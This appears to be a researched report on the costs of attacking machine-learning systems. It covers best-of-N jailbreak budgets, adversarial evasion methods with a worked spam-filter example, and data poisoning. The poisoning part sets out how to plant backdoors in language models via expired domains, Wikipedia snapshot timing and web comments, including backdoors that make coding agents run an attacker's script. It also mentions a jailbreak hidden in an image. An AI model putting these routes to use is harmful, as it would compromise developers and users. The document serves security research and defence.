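The price also depends on when the attacker gives up. Suppose the attack succeeded against 12 of the 20 assistants within five attempts, after an average of three. An attacker who gave up on each assistant after five failed attempts would spend $47.60 in total, or about $4 per success instead of $21. Stopping early suits an attacker who will accept any victim, but not one who wants a particular person's mail and so can't move on to an easier target.

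### Why attempts are not independent

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that p is the same every time, but some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half the targets break on 20% of attempts and the other half never break. The average success rate is 10%, so 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts that 88% of targets will break within 20 attempts, but only 49% will. Repeated failures are a sign that the target is hard. Attempts can also affect each other, since an attacker learns from refusals and a defender may notice the attack and block it.

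Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how targets differ in difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts, N, the share of targets still unbroken is roughly proportional to N^(−α). If α is 0.5, the attacker must make four times as many attempts to halve that share. If all targets were equally hard, the share would shrink exponentially, which is much faster. They often found α below 1. In that range, a few targets are almost unbreakable, which makes the average number of attempts per target infinite in the model, so an attacker with a budget has to abandon some.

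One method used 100 attempts on each harmful request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into a simple formula gave an error of 12.04 points, partly because this approach assumes that a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering a prompt's letters did worse on the first attempt than adding adversarial endings written by a model trained for the task. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the adversarial endings.

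### Success rates without a budget

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks gave them unequal numbers of tries. The jailbreak with an 89% success rate had 392 tries at each request, while the jailbreak with a 31% success rate had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

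They also tested whether simply repeating a request would work. They sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with its answers made more random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge to decide what counted as success. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two systems can make them appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time when both actually fail 50% of the time.

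A budget also needs a suitable unit. Some attacks use much longer queries than others, so *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success rates against the mean number of tokens (pieces of text) per query.

### Measures that include cost

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, October 2026) proposes a cost-aware success rate, ASR_STEP. A failed attack scores 0. A successful one scores 1 − c(K/N)², where K is the number of additional queries after the first, N is the maximum allowed and c sets the penalty. Menon and Cheng chose c = 0.2, so every success scores between 0.8 and 1. They count queries because each one gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

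The scores depend heavily on how steps are counted. The score of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 60% to 48% on the model Zephyr. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models tested, which is the maximum penalty, so the new measure added no information about its efficiency. The gradient search also ran to the end of its budget, but Menon and Cheng counted only its steps up to its best result. The steps spent on failed targets did not lower either attack's score. ASR_STEP is therefore a success rate that gives less credit for slow successes, and it can't be used to calculate a cost per success.

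Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe the attacker's budget instead of adjusting the score. Their subject is extraction by distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The budget has three parts, written (Q, D, P):

- Q is the total number of queries.
- D is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- P is the interface profile, meaning what the interface lets the attacker send and see, and what the provider does to the answers in between.

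Separating Q from D makes sense because good prompts are expensive to write, while asking the same question again costs only another query.

Libon and colleagues tried this on a defence that distorts a model's answers so that copies trained on them perform worse. The original test used one query for each of 5,231 mathematics problems. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers, which needs no further queries, recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy. At the three mildest of five settings, doubling Q recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Letting the attacker fix the first word of each answer, a change in P alone, added about five percentage points. The same defence can therefore look strong or weak depending on the assumed budget. However, (Q, D, P) covers only what a provider can limit, and leaves out the attacker's own computing, including the training of the copy.

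*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores the risk of each attack to a particular system from 0 to 10. The system's owner answers a questionnaire with one type of attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. FRAME uses the answers to give each condition an attack needs, such as how easily this attacker could alter the training data, a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies these scores, so three conditions at 0.5 give a feasibility of 0.125. It then puts the results on a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

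Feasibility times the success rate in published research gives a likelihood, calculated separately for digital and physical versions of the attack and then combined. The risk score is likelihood times impact times ten, capped at ten. (The printed formula for impact multiplies together one minus the severity of each harm, which would make impact fall as harms grow. Shapira and colleagues say that it rises, so they presumably mean one minus that product.)

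FRAME accounts for access better than a query count does, because an attack scores zero if the attacker doesn't meet a necessary condition. It is less useful for measuring cost, because its success rates come from papers with very different budgets and its final score combines the attacker's difficulty with the owner's loss. An easy attack that does little harm can therefore get the same score as a difficult one that does great harm. Zahid and colleagues use another scheme, DREAD, which has the same limitation because it scores damage and the number of people affected alongside ease of attack.

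### The problem of units

Even when every expense is counted, the cost per success isn't comparable across attacks, because success means different things. It may be a hijacked agent, a misread image, a copied model or a person identified in the training data. Copying a model may take thousands of queries and count as a single success, yet the copy may be worth more to a competitor than a thousand advertisements that got past the spam filter.

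Attacks can be ranked by cost only for a stated goal. If the goal is to read a customer's private mail, an attacker could use prompt injection or an inference attack that makes the assistant reproduce messages from its training data. The injection may reach recent mail, while the inference attack can only recover messages the company trained on. If the goal is to build a rival assistant, hijacking a customer's agent is no substitute for extraction, however little it costs.

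Attacks with the same goal may differ in what they require. One might need $50 and a week of skilled work, and another $500 and no skill. Money, skill and the risk of arrest can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, so one attack costs less than another for every attacker only if it requires no more of any component and less of at least one. Otherwise, which attack costs less depends on the attacker. An employee who labels the company's training data already has the access needed to poison it, while an outsider may be unable to buy that access at any price.

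## What does it cost to fool a model with an altered input?

Evasion can take anything from a few minutes' work with an image editor to millions of queries. The effort depends mostly on what the attacker knows about the model, what its owner lets outsiders observe, and whether the attacker needs a particular mistake or just any mistake.

### The gradient method

A classifier f takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the colour values in an image, and returns a score for each possible label. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the scores are from the correct label, y. The attacker looks for a small change d to the input that increases the loss:

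maximise L(f(x + d), y), where no entry of d is larger than e in either direction.

The limit e keeps the change hard to notice. In research on images, e is often 0.05, which lets each colour value move by up to 5% of its range.

The gradient of L with respect to x shows how quickly the loss rises as each entry of x increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to compute an alteration in one step:

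d = e · sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

The sign function turns positive entries into +1 and negative ones into −1. Every entry of the input therefore moves by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the loss.

Suppose the e-mail company's spam filter uses only two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, x₁, measures how many sales phrases a message contains, and x₂ measures how closely its vocabulary matches the customer's earlier mail. The filter computes a score s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5 and converts it into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A message goes to the junk folder if p is above 50%, which happens when s is above zero.

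1. An advertisement has x = (0.6, 0.4). Its score is 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so p is 67% and the filter junks it. The loss, −ln p, is 0.40.
2. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, or −0.33 × (4, −3), which is about (−1.33, 1.00). Its signs are (−1, +1).
3. With e = 0.15, the change is d = (−0.15, +0.15), and the altered message has x = (0.45, 0.55).
4. The new score is 1.8 − 1.65 − 0.5 = −0.35. Now p is 41%, the loss is 0.88, and the advertisement reaches the inbox.

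For a linear filter like this one, no other change within the limit lowers the score more. The step lowers it by e times the total size of the weights, here 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, so any e above 0.1 would have been enough. With n features and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by e·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of features even though no single feature changes by more than e. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is why image classifiers, whose inputs have many thousands of entries, are so easy to fool. When they tried the method at e = 0.25 on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

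A neural network isn't linear, so its gradient is a reliable guide only close to x. Attackers usually take many small steps instead, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming any entry that exceeds the limit. This is called projected gradient descent.

### Attackers who have the weights

Each step of the attack takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Against an ordinary image classifier, a hundred steps take seconds on a single graphics processor, and the electricity costs next to nothing. Open-source libraries contain the code. Getting the weights is the expensive part, unless the developer has published them or the attacker works for the developer.

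Some alterations also spread the fixed cost over many inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal" perturbations, single patterns that make a model misclassify most of the images an attacker adds them to. These patterns often also work on networks with a different design.

Developers can make a model harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced the one-step method's success rate against one type of network from 89.4% to 17.9%. But it makes training more expensive and usually reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

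### Attackers who train a substitute

An attacker without the weights can compute an adversarial example on another model and hope that it also fools the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build that other model using only the target's labels. The attacker collects a small set of typical inputs, has the target label them and trains a substitute on the results. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to find the directions in which its output changes fastest, creates new inputs in those directions and has the target label them. After a few rounds of labelling and retraining, the substitute draws roughly the same boundaries between labels as the target, although it may be a poor copy in other ways.

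Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to a model hosted by Amazon to build a substitute whose adversarial examples fooled the target 96.19% of the time. The rates were 88.94% for a model hosted by Google and 84.24% for one at MetaMind, a smaller company. An attacker needs to make the queries only once, because the finished substitute can produce any number of adversarial examples without contacting the target again.

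An attacker can avoid querying the target by developing the altered input on public substitute models, but an input that fools a substitute doesn't reliably fool the target. Such transfer often fails when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that results also get much worse when the substitute and the target differ in design. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) therefore takes a first guess from substitutes and corrects it with queries to the target.

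### Attackers who can only send queries

Some services return a confidence score with each label. Ilyas and colleagues used these scores to estimate the gradient. They added random noise to one copy of an image, subtracted the same noise from another and compared the scores. Averaging over many pairs gives an approximate gradient, which they used instead of the real one in projected gradient descent. *Square Attack* uses the scores without estimating a gradient. It recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on.

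An attacker who sees only labels gets much less information. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a label normally changes only when the input crosses the boundary between two classes. Most small changes therefore have no visible effect. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) got round this with their Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the model already misclassifies. It moves that image towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that brings back the correct label. Liu and colleagues start from a better guess, a pattern based on the frequencies to which image classifiers are most sensitive. They then reverse parts of the pattern and keep the reversals that bring the boundary closer.

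The figures below are for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with e = 0.05.

| Study | What the attacker sees | Goal | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | A chosen label | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label and its score | A chosen label | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label only | A chosen label | 2.7 million | 90% |
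| *Square Attack*, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong label | 11 | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Top label only | Any wrong label | 36 | 97.5% |

Most of the apparent thousandfold fall in the median between 2018 and 2019 comes from the easier goal. Progress is easier to judge from label-only attacks where any error counts as success. In tests by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack, a well-known method from 2020, succeeded on 20.5% of images within 1,000 queries, while their own method succeeded on 97.5%.

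Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, their median attack would cost about $28 if the attacker sees all the model's scores, $119 if the attacker sees only the top score, and $6,480 if the attacker sees only labels. The 2026 attack that took 36 queries would cost about nine cents.

These medians leave out failed attacks. If each failure uses every query allowed, Liu and colleagues' results work out at about 157 queries per success with a limit of 1,000. With a limit of 100, the attack succeeds on only 66% of images but needs only about 83 queries per success, because the attacker uses fewer queries on difficult images. Adversarial training makes the attack much harder. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet model of a different design, it succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, or about 1,250 queries per success.

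Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, run by Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. They succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries per image, or five cents at the same price. They counted any change in the top label as a success, but on a service with thousands of overlapping labels, that change could be as harmless as "puppy" instead of "dog".

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as needing dozens of queries and label-only attacks as needing thousands. That gap has largely closed for attackers who will accept any error on an undefended model. The paper proposes defending models by distorting their scores, which does little against label-only attacks.

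Forcing a chosen label still takes many queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested label-only attacks of this kind with limits of 500 to 5,000 queries. Much of the difficulty is finding any direction of change that leads to the chosen label. On ImageNet, a direction based on a picture from another class reached the chosen label 0.52% of the time, compared with 10.12% for one based on a picture from the chosen class. At those rates, an attacker would have to try about 190 directions in the first case and ten in the second before starting to shrink the change to an acceptable size.

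Query limits are also higher when the input is altered in other ways. *STROKE* (2026) covers 1% or 2% of an image with visible marks and needs up to a few thousand queries for a high success rate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image generator to produce the altered image and compares attacks at 360 or 720 queries per image.

A service can also look for the attacker's search, which involves many nearly identical images. Blacklight, a defence that does this, caught earlier label-only attacks 95% to 100% of the time, typically within about ten queries. Liu and colleagues then added random noise to each query in their attack. Blacklight's detection rate against that attack fell from 76.5% to zero, and the attack fooled the model on 43% of images within 100 queries.

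### What the laboratory figures leave out

**Query limits.** In the laboratory, researchers can send queries quickly without having their accounts closed. If a service allowed only one query a minute, 36 queries would take just over half an hour, but 2.7 million would take more than five years.

**Unknown systems.** Researchers usually know that a single classifier makes the decision, and they see each result immediately. A commercial filter may combine several models with fixed rules and send doubtful cases to a person. The attacker may not learn which part rejected the input, or may see no result at all.

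Many systems resize, crop or compress an image before the model receives it. This preprocessing can wipe out a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. An attacker who knows the procedure can allow for it. Otherwise, the attacker has to make a larger change or send more queries.

An attacker who can't set a camera's pixels directly has to alter what the camera sees. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. Such an object has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera. The attacker can optimise the pattern over many simulated views, but each step then takes one gradient calculation per view, and the result still needs printing and testing. Object detectors are harder to fool than plain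 classifiers because they examine many overlapping regions of the scene, and the pattern has to work in all of them.

**Inputs that must keep working.** An image is still usable after an attacker slightly changes its colours, but changing a few bytes of a program may stop it from running. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images produce unusable results when researchers apply them directly to network traffic or phishing pages. The spammer in the worked example has the same problem. Following the gradient means reducing x₁ from 0.6 to 0.45, so the spammer has to write an advertisement that uses a quarter fewer sales phrases and still persuades people to buy.

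Because of these omissions, Smith and Ingram (2025) warn in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real situations. They think someone who has already broken into the computers around a model will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical than a mathematical one.

### Alterations made by hand

Many attackers rely on their knowledge of the target instead of gradients. A spammer who has never seen the filter's weights can guess that sales phrases count against a message and ordinary chat counts in its favour. In the worked example, that guess gives the same two signs as the gradient. When the spammer then tests the rewritten advertisement on a private account, they are doing a label-only search, with experience replacing most of the queries.

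The best evidence on phishing comes from a commercial detector that compares web pages by their appearance. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) adds stretched logos to the list. The figures show that criminals use these methods against a working product, but they don't give a success rate, because the sample left out pages that fooled the detector completely and those it confidently blocked.

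People have also tried to fool face recognition. In the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefits, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it. Some people wore masks, and others showed pictures or videos of somebody else, including deepfakes. ID.me detected these attempts, so the count is little help in estimating how often such tricks work. But Vassilev and colleagues also describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, got ID.me to accept fake driving licences with the help of various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

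Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. They report that rudimentary methods can trick many vision models. They tested one model that takes an image and a text prompt together. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the malicious instructions across an image. They don't give a success rate. The attack needed only an image editor and ordinary access to the model. It is a borderline case of evasion, since the team classes it as a jailbreak carried out by prompt injection.

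Hand-made changes suit attackers who will accept any wrong answer, or who only need to get past a filter with two possible answers. It is much harder to guess by hand which pixels to change so that a model gives a picture of a cat one particular wrong label. Hand-made changes also tend to be visible, which matters if a person checks the input. A blurred logo may get past the detector but still put off the victim.

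### Who can mount each form

| Form of evasion | What the attacker needs | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from the model itself | The weights, a graphics processor, some programming | Insiders; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Transfer from a substitute | Training in machine learning, plus a similar public model or several hundred queries | Skilled outsiders |
| Search by scores or labels | An account, published attack code, dozens to thousands of queries | Customers who can program |
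| Physical object | A pattern from one of the methods above, printing, repeated tests with a camera | Specialists with time to experiment |
| Alteration by hand | Ordinary editing tools or props, familiarity with the target | Spammers, phishers and fraudsters |

Published code has made the query attacks much easier to use. Brendel and colleagues released the Boundary Attack in an open-source toolbox, and the code for the 2026 attacks by Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues is also public. Anyone who can run this code against an image service can repeat the published searches without understanding the mathematics. Adapting the attacks to malware or web pages takes more skill, because the attacker has to work out which changes leave the file or page usable.

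## What does it cost to poison a model's training data?

Poisoned text is easy to write, and a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model. It is much harder to get a developer to train on those documents and then to exploit the backdoor in the finished model. Attackers who can contribute to a smaller dataset, or supply a ready-made model, avoid much of that difficulty.

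### Kinds of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker may want from poisoned data:

- **Availability poisoning** makes the model worse for everyone. The simplest method is to submit examples with wrong labels. It may take a large share of the training data, and the owner can usually see the damage in routine accuracy tests.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the model's decision on a few chosen inputs, such as messages from one sender.
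- **Backdoor poisoning** changes the model's behaviour on any input that contains the trigger.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies examples but somebody else labels them. For example, anyone can submit a program to a service that collects suspicious files, but antivirus software labels it. The attacker can mislead the model only through the file's contents, so a clean-label backdoor typically takes more poisoned examples than one where the attacker also controls the labels. Model poisoning alters the weights directly instead of the training data.

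The first backdoor attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the pictures used to train an image classifier and gave those pictures a label of their choice. The classifier learned to give that label to any picture with the patch. In an example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a yellow square makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Against a language model, the attack goes as follows:

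1. The attacker publishes documents in which the trigger, a rare phrase, comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants.
2. A developer collects the documents and trains on them. The model learns to predict what follows the trigger. The phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so no other text teaches the model anything different.
3. After deployment, somebody gives the model an input that contains the trigger.

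### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. The paper tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

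The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

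Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how hard a text is to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

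One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model. With 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents.

Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the largest training set was

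420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%,

or about one token in 619,000. In the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model normally received, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high.

Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

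The researchers planted a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, which made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a harmful request when a trigger followed it. Raising the number of clean examples in Llama's fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Llama still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests.

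### The attacker's bill

One estimate of the cost of writing poisoned text comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, which simulated an attack with medical misinformation. The researchers generated 2,000 false articles, about a million tokens, for $5, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The articles replaced 0.001% of a training set of 100 billion tokens and increased harmful content by 4.8%. For a model trained on two trillion tokens, the researchers estimated a cost of under $100 for 40,000 articles, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*.

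That cost grows with the training set because it is based on poisoning a fixed percentage of the data. If poison has to make up a share s of T tokens and costs c per token, the attacker pays sTc. If the attack instead needs a fixed number n of documents, each t tokens long, the attacker pays ntc regardless of T. The table uses $5 per million tokens and documents of 1,680 tokens.

| Training set | Documents needed at 0.1% | Cost at 0.1% | Cost of 250 documents |
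|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | $60 | $2.10 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | $1,300 | $2.10 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | $50,000 | $2.10 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues trained models on at most 260 billion tokens. Anthropic argues in its own account of the experiment that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty has always been getting any text into the training data. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

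### Harmful backdoors and later training

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it before the model is trained further, but it is one of the less harmful things a backdoor could produce. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safeguards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

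Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In post-training, they used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. This had three stages: example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could change the script at any time.

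After all three stages, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. For the largest model, this implies an average success rate of at least about 8% per try, which is the rate if all prompts were equally vulnerable. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so the developer would not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

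The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the poison. Documents that imitated conversations, with the trigger in the user's message and the command in the reply, succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary prose, such as release notes and forum answers, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule as knowledge, which post-training doesn't correct. Such prose is also harder to filter out.

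But this attack used about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with a weaker version, whose trigger was a rare string of characters. In single runs, this version succeeded on 20.0% of prompts with the full amount, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. So 250 documents may not be enough for a harmful backdoor that has to survive post-training.

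It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the bias was about 19 percentage points both in their smallest model, with 65 million weights, and in their largest, with 1.3 billion. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. In the agent experiment, however, larger models were more vulnerable. The results may differ because this study taught models a general preference, while the agent experiment taught them a command tied to a trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

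### Getting into the training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do it.

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains have expired since the lists were published, and anyone who buys one can put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections, for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly a seventh of a cent each.

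The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so an attacker with a particular goal needs domains whose images already have suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues chose 1,000 such images from domains that cost up to $1,000 in total, replaced them in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The researchers also bought a few expired domains, watched the traffic for six months and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had done so. Six collections now include hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. Users who check them are safe from this attack, but the check also rejects files with harmless changes. In one older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the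 originals.

Their second method is to insert a false statement into a Wikipedia article just before the article is copied into a snapshot. Developers usually train on these snapshots, which at the time started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. The false statement would stay in the snapshot even if editors removed it from the live page minutes later. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on editing.

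Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, so Graf and colleagues looked at comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that an attempted comment reaches the training set by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of crawled pages have a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survive when software extracts the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the filters for format, language and quality.

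The product is 0.13%, so 250 poisoned pages would take about 190,000 attempts. Most of these would fail because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who looked for comment sections first would need only about 6,300 comments. To get half a million documents into the training set, as in the agent experiment, that attacker would need more than 12 million comments.

The real numbers are probably higher. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved pages instead of posting on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators. Their comments were also only about 38 words long, much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment.

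Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the kind of gibberish poison Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. They also ruled out poisoning through advertisements, because ad text doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from web pages.

### Waiting, testing and delivering the trigger

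The COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year to assemble, and training and post-training come after that. An attacker can't speed up any of these steps and may never learn which datasets a developer used.

Someone attempting evasion can see after each query whether it worked, but a poisoner has to wait until the developer releases a model. If the backdoor then fails, the cause could be the crawler, the filters or post-training, and the attacker has no easy way to find out which.

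An attacker can rehearse the attack, but only by training a model. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' study took about nine hours to train on four machines with H100 graphics processors. If each machine had eight processors and each processor cost $2 an hour, one run would cost about $580, more than 200 times the cost of writing 250 documents. The model would still be far smaller than a commercial one. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model.

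An attacker who has planted a rare trigger phrase in an agent's training data still has to put that phrase on a web page or in a document that the agent will read. This takes the same access as indirect prompt injection.

Hu and colleagues show one way to avoid delivering the trigger. Their most successful trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's own computers would supply in normal use. But the attacker then can't choose when the backdoor acts, which makes early discovery more likely.

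### Cheaper entry points

| Entry point | What the attacker avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Crawlers and billions of competing documents | Access to data that is usually private |
| A shared model | Data collection, filters and the developer's training | Persuading people to use the model |
| A system that keeps learning from users | Most of the waiting, and much of the uncertainty about results | Enough accounts or submissions to have an effect |

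Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and the attacker's examples come later in training, so fewer stages remain that could weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues, who needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen phrases negatively. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so an attacker might take a job with one, a possibility that Souly and colleagues say researchers have not studied much. The cost would depend on recruitment, bribery or a break-in rather than on the number of examples.

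Developers who download public datasets for fine-tuning make poisoning easier for the attacker. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

An attacker who publishes a model controls its weights and can test a backdoor before release. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, July 2026) reported an experiment that did this for about $100. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes the result as an open-weight model with a hidden backdoor that could run code remotely or steal data.

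Other researchers have edited a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

These prices don't include the cost of finding users. Attackers do try to spread harmful files through model-sharing sites. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest such site, in early 2024, and more in 2025. These files contained ordinary malware that ran when somebody loaded the model, so they are not evidence of poisoned behaviour. The same is true of a fake component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, that stole data from developers' computers in late 2022.

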